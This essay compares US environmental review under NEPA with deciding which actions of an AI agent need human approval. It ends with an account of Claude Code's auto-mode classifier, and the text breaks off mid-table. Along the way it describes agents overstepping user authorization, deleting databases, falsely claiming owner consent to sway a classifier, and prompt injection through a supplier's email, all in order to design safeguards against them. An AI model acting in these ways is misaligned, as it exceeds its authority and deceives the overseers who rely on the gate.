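# Deciding which actions of an autonomous agent need human approval

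## Why an agent cannot ask about every action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions can cause irreversible harm. People who run agents therefore usually want some actions to wait for a person's approval, but it is difficult to choose which ones.

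Governments have had a version of this problem for much longer. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required agencies of the United States government to examine the environmental consequences of what they do before they do it. Those agencies take far too many decisions to study each one at length. They have had to settle which decisions get a long study, which get a short one and which get almost none, and their opponents have often taken them to court over the answer. Much of that argument concerns questions that also arise with agents: how large a consequence must be before it deserves attention, and what to do when many small consequences add up or when someone splits a large project into small ones. (The words are unluckily close. An agency is a government body; an agent is software.)

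### Agents, gates and approval prompts

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the task and what has happened so far, then proposes one step. Ordinary software executes the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next. An *action* is one such step. It can be as minor as opening an email or as serious as wiring $40,000 to a supplier.

A check called the *gate* can run after the agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. The gate allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. It may be a short list of rules, a second model that examines each proposal, or both. If the gate sends the action to a person, they see an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse the action, and the agent waits for the reply.

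In a hypothetical example, a company with thirty employees has an agent handle its purchasing. The agent reads the purchasing mailbox, updates the stock spreadsheet and supplier files, orders goods and pays invoices. On an ordinary day it takes about 500 actions: 300 only read something, 140 edit files, 35 send messages, 15 place orders and 10 pay invoices.

Approving all 500 at 20 seconds each would take the owner about 2 hours 47 minutes every working day. Twenty seconds is long enough to read an amount and a supplier's name, but not to open the invoice and compare it with the order. Allowing two minutes each for that comparison would raise the total to 16 hours 40 minutes, and the owner would do better to go back to purchasing by hand. The owner's checks would also be likely to get worse, since people who face a long run of harmless prompts tend to start allowing them unread.

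The owner could also turn the prompts off. That would save the whole 2 hours 47 minutes, but nothing would then stop a mistaken payment from reaching the bank.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *miss* lets a harmful action through, and a *false alarm* stops a harmless one, whether the gate blocks it or only holds it for a person to review. Holding every action for approval eliminates the gate's own misses but makes every harmless action a false alarm, while letting every action through avoids false alarms but misses every harmful action.

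When harmful actions are rare, most of the prompts from even a fairly good gate will be false alarms, and catching the last harmful action can add many more. Suppose that on a bad day 5 of the 500 actions are harmful, and that the gate stops 4 of them along with 5 percent of the 495 harmless ones, or about 25. The owner sees 29 prompts, which take just under ten minutes, and roughly one in seven concerns real harm. One harmful action gets through. If a stricter gate stops all 5 but also stops 20 percent of the harmless actions, the owner sees 104 prompts, which take about 35 minutes, and only about one in 21 concerns real harm.

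Whether it is worth interrupting a person to check an action depends on what the action could do if nobody checked it. A wrong figure in the stock spreadsheet may take a minute to correct, while a payment to a fraudster may lose the month's profit. The decision to ask should therefore depend on how serious a mistake could be as well as how likely it is. Environmental lawyers use *significance* for the degree of possible consequence above which an action gets closer review, and the term works for agents too.

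### Three levels of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires a "detailed statement" from any agency that proposes "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A major federal action is, roughly, one subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. This includes projects the government licenses or funds as well as those it builds, so a private solar farm may need a NEPA review because it crosses federal land. More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025).

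An agency with a proposal first determines whether NEPA applies. NEPA does not apply to some actions, for instance because a statute exempts them or because the law leaves the agency no choice. There are three levels of review for the rest.

The lightest review is the *categorical exclusion*. Once an agency finds that a category of actions normally has no significant effect on the environment, it can approve actions in that category without a detailed study. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) points out that this is still a review under the act, not an exemption from it. Someone has to confirm that the case fits the category and that nothing unusual about it makes a significant effect likely.

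Next, if no exclusion applies, the agency prepares an *environmental assessment* when it expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. The assessment ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or in a determination that significant effects are likely. If they are likely, the agency must prepare an *environmental impact statement*, a full study that includes alternatives to the project and public comments. An agency that already knows the effects will be significant may skip the assessment.

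*NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) gives everyday examples of each level. The table lists them with the time each level takes or may take and the number of pages the law allows.

| Level of review | Typical projects | Time | Page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Routine maintenance, signs in a national park, renewal of a lease | Days or weeks in practice | None |
| Environmental assessment | A small visitor center, a larger parking lot | One year at most, unless the agency extends it | 75 |
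| Environmental impact statement | A highway, a terminal for liquid natural gas, a large mine | Two years at most, unless the agency extends it | 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects |

Impact statements have often run well past those limits. In recent years the final versions took 2.8 years on average and filled 661 pages, according to government figures in E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*.

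Very few projects get that far. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimates from agency information that exclusions make up over 95 percent of all NEPA analyses. The best recent count covers only energy-related reviews. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force, examined 31,508 of them in a public collection of NEPA documents, most of them dating from 2000 to 2025. Exclusions made up 91 percent, and the two longer forms of review made up the rest. Exclusions were 96 percent of 19,370 reviews at the Department of Energy and 87 percent of 11,375 at the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after much of the federal government's land.

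Those two agencies supply nearly 98 percent of the reviews in the count, so the 91 percent figure describes them rather than the whole government. The collection is missing many reviews from other agencies, such as the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. If the missing reviews are mostly exclusions, which produce the least paperwork, the true share is higher. Probably at least 90 percent of federal reviews end at the lightest level, and perhaps 95 percent do.

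If that proportion of the purchasing agent's actions, 95 percent, ran without a prompt, the owner would have 25 a day to review. At 20 seconds each, they would take 8 minutes 20 seconds. The owner could instead spend the original 2 hours 47 minutes on those 25, which would allow 6 minutes 40 seconds for each, enough to open the invoice and telephone the supplier. Sorting the actions is as useful for letting the owner check the remaining cases carefully as it is for saving time.

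A company's purchases may not divide the way federal projects do, and a high clearance rate is not an achievement in itself. Zapatka and Landau argue that the integrity of exclusions depends on using the right level of review for each action, and that a few very large projects can matter more than thousands of small ones. They find some sign that projects are sorted by size, since solar projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get the longer reviews. A gate that lets 95 percent of an agent's actions through needs similar evidence that the other 5 percent are the ones that matter.

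### How the law has changed since 2023

For most of NEPA's history, the act did not mention categorical exclusions. They came from CEQ, which issued guidelines in 1970 and then, on President Carter's order, regulations in 1978 that bound the whole government. Agencies added their own procedures to match.

In June 2023 Congress wrote the main parts of this system into the statute through the Fiscal Responsibility Act. The statute now defines a categorical exclusion as a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". When an exclusion applies, the agency does not have to prepare either of the longer documents. The 2023 amendments also set the deadlines and page limits in the table above, let agencies adopt each other's exclusions, and limited the requirement for an impact statement to significant effects that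 are "reasonably foreseeable". A smaller amendment in July 2025 allowed project sponsors to pay a fee for a faster review.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the Carter order, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that without it CEQ might have no power to bind other agencies. It withdrew all of its NEPA regulations, effective April 11, 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final that January. CEQ had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response.

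Each agency now works from its own procedures. The departments of the Interior, Energy, Defense, Transportation, Agriculture and Commerce, among others, published the first batch around the beginning of July 2025. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks the changes, notes that several of these agencies replaced regulations with non-binding guidance. Interior did so only partly. Under its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), most of its procedures are now in a handbook that it can revise quickly, but it kept its rules on categorical exclusions as regulations so that nobody would doubt they were still valid. In USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), the department instead kept one set of regulations for the whole department and removed several that belonged to its component agencies.

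The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) still gives agencies advice, but it isn't binding. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), CEQ supplied a template for agency procedures. In *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (April 2026), it advises agencies to check whether an exclusion fits before they begin either of the longer documents, and it counts more than 2,000 exclusions across more than 80 agencies.

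The courts have moved in the same direction. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that its own decision might encourage.

The act may soon change again. The Senate passed a large permitting bill on November 19, 2026 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026), and the House sent it to the president on December 1 by a vote of 249 to 176. The bill would set deadlines of one year and two years for environmental reviews, the same lengths that the 2023 amendments introduced (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). Unless the bill takes effect, the act as amended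 in 2023 and 2025 continues to apply.

This matters more to a lawyer than to someone designing an approval gate. The definitions in the 1978 regulations, including the one of cumulative effects, no longer bind any agency. But the arguments for and against them are as good or bad as they were before, and those arguments might also apply to software.

### Where the comparison is weak

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to find out and write down what a project would do to the environment, but the agency may then go ahead whatever it finds. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The person who answers an agent's approval prompt can stop the action, much as a regulator can stop a private company from starting work by refusing a permit. But that person has no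 duty to study the action and often has very little information about it. Anyone who borrows from NEPA for agents has to keep the veto and add some of the missing information. For a payment, this would include what it is for, who receives it, and whether the company could get it back.

An agency that proposes a project, such as a highway, commonly also judges whether the project's effects are significant. Since 2023, the law has required agencies to set up procedures that let a project's private sponsor draft the study under the agency's supervision. The outside check comes later, when opponents sue and a court decides whether the agency's judgment was arbitrary. Lawsuits are common enough in some fields to keep agencies careful. Dobkin cites an estimate that they follow 1.9 percent of the Department of Energy's impact statements and as many as 30.8 percent of the Forest Service's, and that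 the median case lasts 23 months.

An agent that rated its own actions, and skipped the prompt whenever it rated one minor, would be in the same position as the agency, but with no opponents to take it to court. The company's owner can avoid this by making the gate separate software that the agent cannot change. But the owner cannot count on anyone to sue if the gate is too lax. Unless someone at the company reviews the record of what the gate let pass, its mistakes may stay hidden until a supplier or the bank calls, and by then the money has usually gone. A court can sometimes halt an approved highway before construction begins, but a payment may go out a second after the gate clears it.

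The last large difference is speed. Even a categorical exclusion takes an agency days or weeks, far longer than anyone will spend on an approval prompt, and software decides in a fraction of a second whether to show a prompt at all. At 500 actions a day and 250 working days a year, the purchasing agent takes 125,000 actions annually, so one small company's agent operates at about the same scale as NEPA across the entire federal government. Nobody could give each of those actions even the light review that an agency gives a proposal to put up a sign.

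For this reason, the most useful part of NEPA practice is probably what agencies do before any particular case comes up. When a federal agency establishes an exclusion, it decides once about a category and then applies the decision many times. An agent's closest equivalent is the *allow rule*, a standing permission that lets every action matching a pattern run without a prompt. The owner of the purchasing company cannot spend a week considering one reorder of printer paper, but could reasonably spend a week on the rule for all reorders, including its price limit and list of suppliers, because that rule may cover several thousand orders a year.

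## What makes an action significant

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an impact statement for major federal actions that "significantly" affect the environment, but Congress did not define the word. Judges and officials have been trying to define it since the early 1970s.

### A jail in lower Manhattan

One early attempt to define a significant action was *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned a jail for some 449 people that the government was building in lower Manhattan, close to apartments and Chinatown. Neighbors sued after the General Services Administration, which puts up federal buildings, decided that the jail would not significantly affect the environment and prepared no impact statement.

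The judges pointed out that almost every major federal action harms somebody's environment a little, so the word "significantly" would add nothing if any harm were enough. They told agencies to consider how far the harm would exceed what existing uses of the area cause, and how large it would be in absolute terms, including what it adds to conditions that are already bad. Another highway in an area that has many usually matters less than a highway through a roadless park, but another factory in an industrial district may push pollution past what people there can bear.

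A jail larger than the proposed one, with about 1,200 prisoners, already stood within two or three blocks of the apartments, and the agency predicted in a 25-page assessment that the new jail would add little traffic or noise. The court still sent the case back because the agency had made no finding on whether the jail would increase crime nearby. It also ordered agencies to notify the public and accept evidence before deciding that a project is not significant.

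Chief Judge Friendly wrote in dissent that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous", and he thought Congress meant something near the low end. He also objected that the majority had turned a preliminary decision into "a kind of mini-impact statement", which would be too much work for a trivial project and might replace the full study of a doubtful one. The majority replied that replacing one adjective with another would not help an agency decide.

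Friendly's complaint about the burden involved applies even more to agents than to jails. If a person has to spend 20 seconds deciding whether an action should trigger a prompt, they might as well have seen the prompt. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, using factors it can check.

The majority's two factors are usable. When the purchasing agent orders more paper from the usual supplier, it adds little to what the company already does. But comparing an action with existing practice is not enough by itself, because only an absolute limit would catch gradual growth. If an agent's orders grow by 5 percent a week, each week looks much like the one before, yet after a year the orders are more than 12 times as large.

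### Context and intensity

The 1978 regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) contained a longer definition. CEQ's *§ 1508.27 Significantly* (2015), the version in the 2015 edition of the federal regulations, required agencies to consider *context* and *intensity*. Context is the setting in which people feel the effect, such as the locality, the region or society as a whole. Context matters for agents' actions too. A large manufacturer would barely notice losing $10,000, but the same loss might equal a month's profit for a company with thirty employees.

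Intensity is the severity of the effect, and CEQ listed ten things to consider in judging it. The table pairs each with a possible counterpart for the purchasing agent.

| What agencies had to consider | Possible counterpart for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Harmful and beneficial effects, even if the balance is good | A switch to a cheaper supplier that ends a long relationship |
| Public health or safety | A substitute part for safety equipment |
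| Unique features of the area, such as wetlands | A folder that also holds payroll records |
| Highly controversial effects | A command whose result the manual and the test run disagree about |
| Highly uncertain or unknown risks | A tool the agent has never used |
| A precedent for later actions | A first order that the agent will copy every month |
| A link to other actions that add up to something significant | The latest of many small payments to one account |
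| Loss of historic, scientific or cultural resources | The only copy of old contracts |
| Endangered species and their habitat | A small supplier that could not survive a late payment |
| A threatened violation of environmental law | A purchase that breaks safety or tax rules |

CEQ gave no weights for these factors, so an agency could reach almost any answer by stressing some over others. The list also kept changing. CEQ deleted the definition in 2020, restored it in 2024 with eight intensity factors, and proposed six in a draft template in April 2025 (Martin and Perls, 2025, *Decoding Agencies’ New NEPA Procedures*). The final version, CEQ's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, has five factors that agencies "may" consider: short- and long-term effects, beneficial and adverse effects, public health and safety, economic effects, and quality of life. It omits uncertainty, precedent and cumulative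 harm, as well as the violation of environmental laws, which was still in the April draft.

The shorter list is easier to apply, but it would be a bad one to copy for agents. An agent can repeat an action quickly, so a bad precedent can lead to a hundred bad orders within days. An agent using an unfamiliar tool may also have no idea what the tool will do. The template does keep one sensible response to ignorance, an environmental assessment for effects whose significance is unknown.

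### Significance as a risk threshold

In *The Risk in Discretion* (2016), the law professor Jamison Colburn argues for treating significance as a risk threshold. An agency would estimate how large a harm could be, how probable it is, and how uncertain both estimates are. Colburn thinks the 1978 regulations blur these together in the word "effect". In one of his examples, the noise at a redevelopment might exceed the housing department's own guidelines. The department called the noise impact minor, and a court accepted this, without separating how loud the noise would be from how likely it was.

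Colburn's argument describes only part of the case law. A federal trial court held in 1991 that the risk of an accident is its severity multiplied by its probability, and an appeals court held in 2012 that agencies must look at both. But the Supreme Court has required a reasonably close causal link between a project and its effects, and has excused agencies from considering effects they have no power to prevent. An agency can disregard even a large and probable harm on either ground. Courts also disagree about whether uncertainty is enough to require an impact statement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has treated it as enough, while the Second Circuit has not. Colburn concedes that no precedent requires any particular kind of risk assessment, so his argument works better as advice to agencies than as an account of what the law requires.

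Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size usually works well as a measure of an action's significance, but it can hide how severe the loss would be. Suppose an agent makes purchases for a company that would hardly notice losing $100 but would go out of business if it lost $10 million. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $10 million both give an expected loss of $10. People are also worst at estimating very small probabilities.

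Until 1986, CEQ required agencies that could not get essential information for an impact statement to analyze the worst case, however improbable. It then replaced this rule with a duty to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supports the analysis. A gate could make a similar compromise by setting a fixed ceiling on losses, so that a person reviews any action that could plausibly ruin the company, whatever its estimated probability.

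For agents, it seems clearer to use *significance* only for the size of an action's possible consequences and to estimate the chance of error separately. Someone can then combine the two estimates to decide whether an approval prompt is worth the interruption.

Colburn also wants agencies to compare old predictions with what happened, including predictions that nothing significant would happen. He cites a 1987 study in which Paul Culhane found few inaccurate forecasts in impact statements, mainly because the forecasts were too vague to be wrong. A company can better check predictions about an agent's actions. The purchasing agent makes about 2,500 payments a year, and the owner can compare the gate's estimates with the bank statements.

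### What to check before an agent acts

For an agent, the ten factors reduce to a handful of questions that software can often answer:

- How much harm would the action do if it were wrong?
- Can anyone undo it, how completely, and how soon must they start?
- How many people does it affect? An email to one supplier and an email to 3,000 customers may contain the same mistake.
- Whose property does it touch? The company can restore its own files from a backup, but not a supplier's, and the supplier never agreed to the risk.
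- Did the user authorize it?

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to differences like these. It used 157 recorded tasks to build 1,249 test cases, many of which change one property of a situation and keep the rest as similar as possible. The properties were the intensity of the harm, the number of people or things affected, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intercept the action, and whether anyone can reverse it. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in one version and an intensive care monitor in another.

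Twenty models proposed a next step in each case, and a panel of language models judged whether the step was safe. The leading models proposed something unsafe in 5 to 7 percent of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40 percent of cases where there was none. The rates in live systems may differ because the models only wrote down a next step, but these results are another reason to keep the gate separate from the agent.

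Oversight had the largest reported effect. When the researchers removed the check before execution, 52.3 percent of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Still, a check doesn't change how significant an action is. A confirmation screen makes a mistake such as leaking a file easier to catch, but it doesn't reduce the damage if nobody catches the mistake.

An approval gate probably can't use all these distinctions in fine detail. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that classifies actions only by reversibility and by the damage a mistake would do. Huang and Zhou warn that a classification that is too coarse blocks safe actions, while one that is too fine becomes tedious to maintain.

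### Hard pairs

Suppose the purchasing agent copies the company's price list to a private folder in its cloud storage. If this was a mistake, someone can delete the copy. But if the agent copies the list to a folder that anyone on the internet can open, competitors may save it within minutes, and deleting it will not get it back from them. The two commands differ by only a few characters. To distinguish them, a gate must check who can read the destination, as well as the type of command and the file.

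An action's significance is separate from its probability of error. An agent might pay $400 to an account it has paid every month for three years, and then $400 to an account whose details arrived by email this morning. At most $400 is at stake each time, but the second payment is much more likely to be wrong because fraudsters often send new bank details.

Authorization is separate from significance. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose checking whether the agent has understood the request, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. The severity of the action determines how confident the system must be that all four hold. In their example, an agent may rebook a business trip without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. They have not tested the scheme, but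 they are right to separate permission from severity. If the owner tells the agent to pay a $40,000 invoice, the payment is authorized but still significant, since the agent could misread the amount. If the agent rearranges the owner's browser bookmarks unasked, the action is unauthorized but trivial. Lack of authorization often makes an action more likely to be wrong, and may be reason enough to block it, but it does not make the consequences larger.

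People also tend to confuse significance with resemblance to a famous accident. Agents have made the news by deleting company databases, and an owner who has read about such a case may want to approve every deletion. But most deletions remove temporary files that the agent made recently. Changing the account number in a supplier's record looks like clerical work, yet it could send every later payment to a thief.

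The judges in *Hanly* had a similar disagreement. CEQ's early guidelines called for impact statements on projects with "highly controversial" effects. The majority took this to mean a real dispute about what the effects would be, while Friendly thought that intense opposition was enough. The majority's reading is more useful for agents. An approval prompt makes sense when nobody is sure what a command will do, but not merely because the command looks alarming.

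### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the *residual loss* if a wrong action goes ahead, meaning the harm left after everyone has undone or recovered what they can. Let *r* be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the loss caused by asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay.

Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p × L*. With a prompt, some errors still get past the reviewer, so the expected loss is *p × (1 − r) × L*, and the company also pays *c*. The prompt is worthwhile if it costs less in total, which simplifies to:

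**r × p × L > c**

Suppose an agent is about to make a $10,000 payment that nobody could recover. If 1 in 1,000 such payments is wrong and the reviewer always catches the error, *r × p × L* is 1 × 0.001 × $10,000, or $10. Asking costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour), so the gate should require approval. Over 1,000 payments, the owner would spend $2,000 on prompts, nearly all for correct payments, and avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

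No reviewer catches every error, and measured catch rates can be far below 100%. In this example, the approval prompt is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than one error in five.

Reviewers also refuse actions that were correct. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a correct action, and *M* the cost of doing so, such as a late fee or a missed delivery. The condition becomes:

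**r × p × L > c + (1 − p) × q × M**

If the owner wrongly refuses 2 percent of correct payments, and each wrong refusal costs $300, that adds about $5.99 to the cost of each prompt, for a total of $7.99. The prompt is still just worthwhile. At 3 percent the total is $10.99, and the company would do better not to ask. An overcautious reviewer can therefore cancel the benefit of a prompt even if they catch every error.

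The hardest number to get is usually *p*. Leaving wrongful refusals aside, the prompt in this example stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If the company has made 1,000 of these payments without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 payments without an error. At ten payments a day, that is six years, and the agent will have changed several times by then. A good record over a few months is therefore weak evidence for removing prompts on large payments.

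The rule measures only the value of a prompt, so an action that doesn't justify one may still be unsafe. Suppose the agent wants to run a long program that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and the owner can't read code. The owner would catch nothing, so *r* is zero and a prompt is worthless, but the expected loss is still $500. The company should block the program, run it on a copy of the data, or find someone who can read it.

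An action that falls below the threshold can still do harm. If an action has an expected loss of $1.90 and a prompt costs $2, asking about it is wasteful. But a thousand such actions have an expected loss of $1,900, so a gate may also need a budget for the total expected loss from actions it allows without asking.

### Why irreversible actions deserve extra weight

Irreversible actions tend to have a large residual loss, and two economics papers from 1974 give a further reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* analyze irreversible decisions about which people will know more later, such as whether to build on a natural area. Someone who compares only the average outcome of building with that of not building will build too often, because the comparison leaves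 out the chance to wait, learn more and then choose. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete some old invoices, which would save $300 in storage fees over the next year. There is a 10 percent chance of a tax audit, in which the missing invoices would cost the company $2,500. Deleting them today saves $300 and has an expected loss of $250, so it looks $50 better than keeping them. But the tax office will announce its audits in a month. If the company waits, it pays $25 for the extra month. There is then a 90 percent chance that it can delete the invoices safely and save the remaining $275, and otherwise it keeps them. Waiting is therefore worth $247.50, nearly five times as much as deleting today.

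The prompting rule would miss this because the owner doesn't know today whether there will be an audit. A delay helps, and the gate can create one automatically by moving the invoices to a folder that empties after 60 days.

The extra weight is justified only if waiting is likely to bring useful information. If the company would never hear about an audit in advance, deleting the invoices would still be worth $50 today but only $25 a month later. Delay can also remove an option, as when a supplier's discount expires at midnight.

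Reversibility is a matter of degree. Some email services let a sender cancel a message for a few seconds after sending it. A deleted file may stay in the trash for 30 days. A bank can sometimes recall a payment if the company notices the mistake soon enough. If recalls of a $10,000 payment succeed half the time, and each attempt takes two hours of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the expected loss from a mistaken payment is $5,120, including the employee's time. An estimate like this is more useful for an approval gate than a label of "reversible" or "irreversible".

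### Formal measures of impact

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, tried to define impact mathematically so that nobody would have to list every possible harm in advance. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase gets a penalty because no later action can restore the vase.

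Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. Their method gives the agent some extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them, for better or worse. The penalty grows with the sum, over all the extra goals, of

**| Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |**

where *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the score the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best at that goal.

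The early experiments used small grid worlds. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli made attainable utility preservation work in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, with only one randomly generated extra goal. An office is much harder to model than a game, and the penalty for an action depends on what the model includes. Posting the price list publicly leaves every file where it was, so a measure that tracks only files would give it almost no penalty, while one that also tracks who has read them would give it a large one. A programmer would have to decide beforehand that readers matter, which is the sort of decision the measures were supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers working on language-model agents have mostly gone back to describing kinds of harm in words, as Shang and colleagues do.

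### Money, privacy and injury

The prompting rule compares a loss with a few minutes of someone's time, so both must be in the same units. Many people would object that no single scale can compare lost money with a breach of privacy or a broken arm. NEPA raises the same difficulty because it requires agencies to give proper weight to environmental values that nobody has quantified. In *Hanly*, the judges doubted that the neighbors' distaste for living near a jail could count, because it was so hard to measure. A gate that counts only harms it can quantify will tend to ignore harms like these.

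The objection is right about exact prices, but the rule rarely needs them. With the numbers from the payment example, the owner only has to decide whether a harm is worse than losing $2,000. Publishing an employee's medical record clearly is, while saving a customer's name in the wrong internal folder probably isn't. If the owner's best guess is a range, such as $500 to $50,000, the gate can require approval whenever the top of the range is over the threshold.

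Owners who will not put a price on an injury can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that a person reviews anything that might hurt someone, however little money is involved. But much of what a company buys can hurt someone, including kitchen knives, cleaning fluid and replacement tires. The owner will therefore have to ignore risks below some probability, and choosing that probability means weighing a small risk of injury against the burden of more prompts. Separate limits are probably still better, because the owner can make the choice once, with some care, for a whole class of purchases.

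Losses that fall on other people are harder to deal with. Responding to a prompt takes the owner's time, but if the agent publishes a customer's home address, the customer suffers most of the harm. The estimate of *L* should count the customer's loss in full. If it includes only the company's losses, it will be too low, and the gate will prompt the owner too rarely. For some harms, the owner cannot consent on the customer's behalf, so the gate should block the action instead of prompting.

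## Sorting actions into levels of review

An agent can take hundreds of actions a day, too many to review each one for everything that might make it significant. Most working systems therefore start with a few quick checks and save the slower ones for actions the quick checks don't settle. Federal agencies sort their projects this way, and so do the permission systems that AI companies have built for agents.

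### The order of questions under NEPA

CEQ's 2025 template for agency procedures puts the questions in a fixed order, starting with whether NEPA applies.

If NEPA does apply, the agency looks for a categorical exclusion. It checks its own list, then considers borrowing another agency's exclusion, and then writing a new one or revising an old one. If an exclusion fits the project, the agency still checks for *extraordinary circumstances*, features of the particular case that may make a normally excluded action significant. Even if it finds some, the agency can use the exclusion if it decides that significant harm is unlikely, or if it changes the project to avoid the harm.

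Only when no exclusion works does the agency choose between an environmental assessment and an impact statement.

This order saves much work, since probably at least 90 percent of federal reviews end at an exclusion. It also makes mistakes at the early questions serious, because if an agency wrongly decides that an exclusion covers a project, nobody studies the project's effects. The same is true of an approval gate for agents, where an action that leaves the sequence early never reaches the more careful checks.

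### One command through auto mode

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic, mainly for writing software. In its *auto mode*, a second AI model, the *classifier*, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in auto mode unless a setting changes this, so this is now the usual form of review for many people who use agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sequence of checks.

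Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Claude Code and keeps the stock spreadsheet and supplier files in its project folder. The owner writes, "Please tidy up last year's purchase orders." The agent finds 1,200 of them in cloud storage that the company's accountant also uses, and proposes a command that would delete them all.

The gate first compares the command with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, and with any allow rules the owner has written. The agent's search for the orders would have passed at this point. The deletion matches nothing on the list, and the owner has no rule for it. (Auto mode suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.)

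Next, the gate checks whether the action is a file edit inside the project folder. These edits skip the classifier because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. An update to the stock spreadsheet would pass at this step. The deletion affects storage outside the folder, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a *quick filter* that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass it. If the filter flags an action, the same material goes to a *slower check*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. The model compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorized.

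One rule covers mass deletion from cloud storage, and no exception applies. The owner asked for tidying but did not mention deletion or the shared storage. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so the slower check should block the command.

When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer way, not to work around the block, before anyone interrupts the owner. It might propose moving the orders to an archive folder instead, and the gate would then check that command from the beginning. An agency does something similar when it changes a project so that an exclusion still applies. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program stops.

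### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its commands and other actions). Auto mode removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, the purchasing agent might wrongly write that the owner has already agreed to the deletion. Without that claim, the classifier has to compare the command with what the owner wrote.

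Auto mode also removes the text that the agent has read in files, emails and web pages, because some of it may contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an outsider has planted to take control of the agent. If a supplier's email tricks the agent into posting the company's passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the email. It doesn't need the email to judge the action, because the owner never asked anyone to post the passwords.

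The drawback is that if the agent proposes to cancel order 4471, and the owner never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in the order system or made it up. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for better protection from prompt injection.

The company also tested the classifier with other inputs. Restoring the agent's messages and the text from tools made it worse at catching agents that had overstepped. Supplying only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

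Authorization becomes harder to trace when an agent hands part of its task to another agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would be, so whatever the instruction requests looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

### Published error rates

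Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions with Claude Code. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company and on 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
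|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
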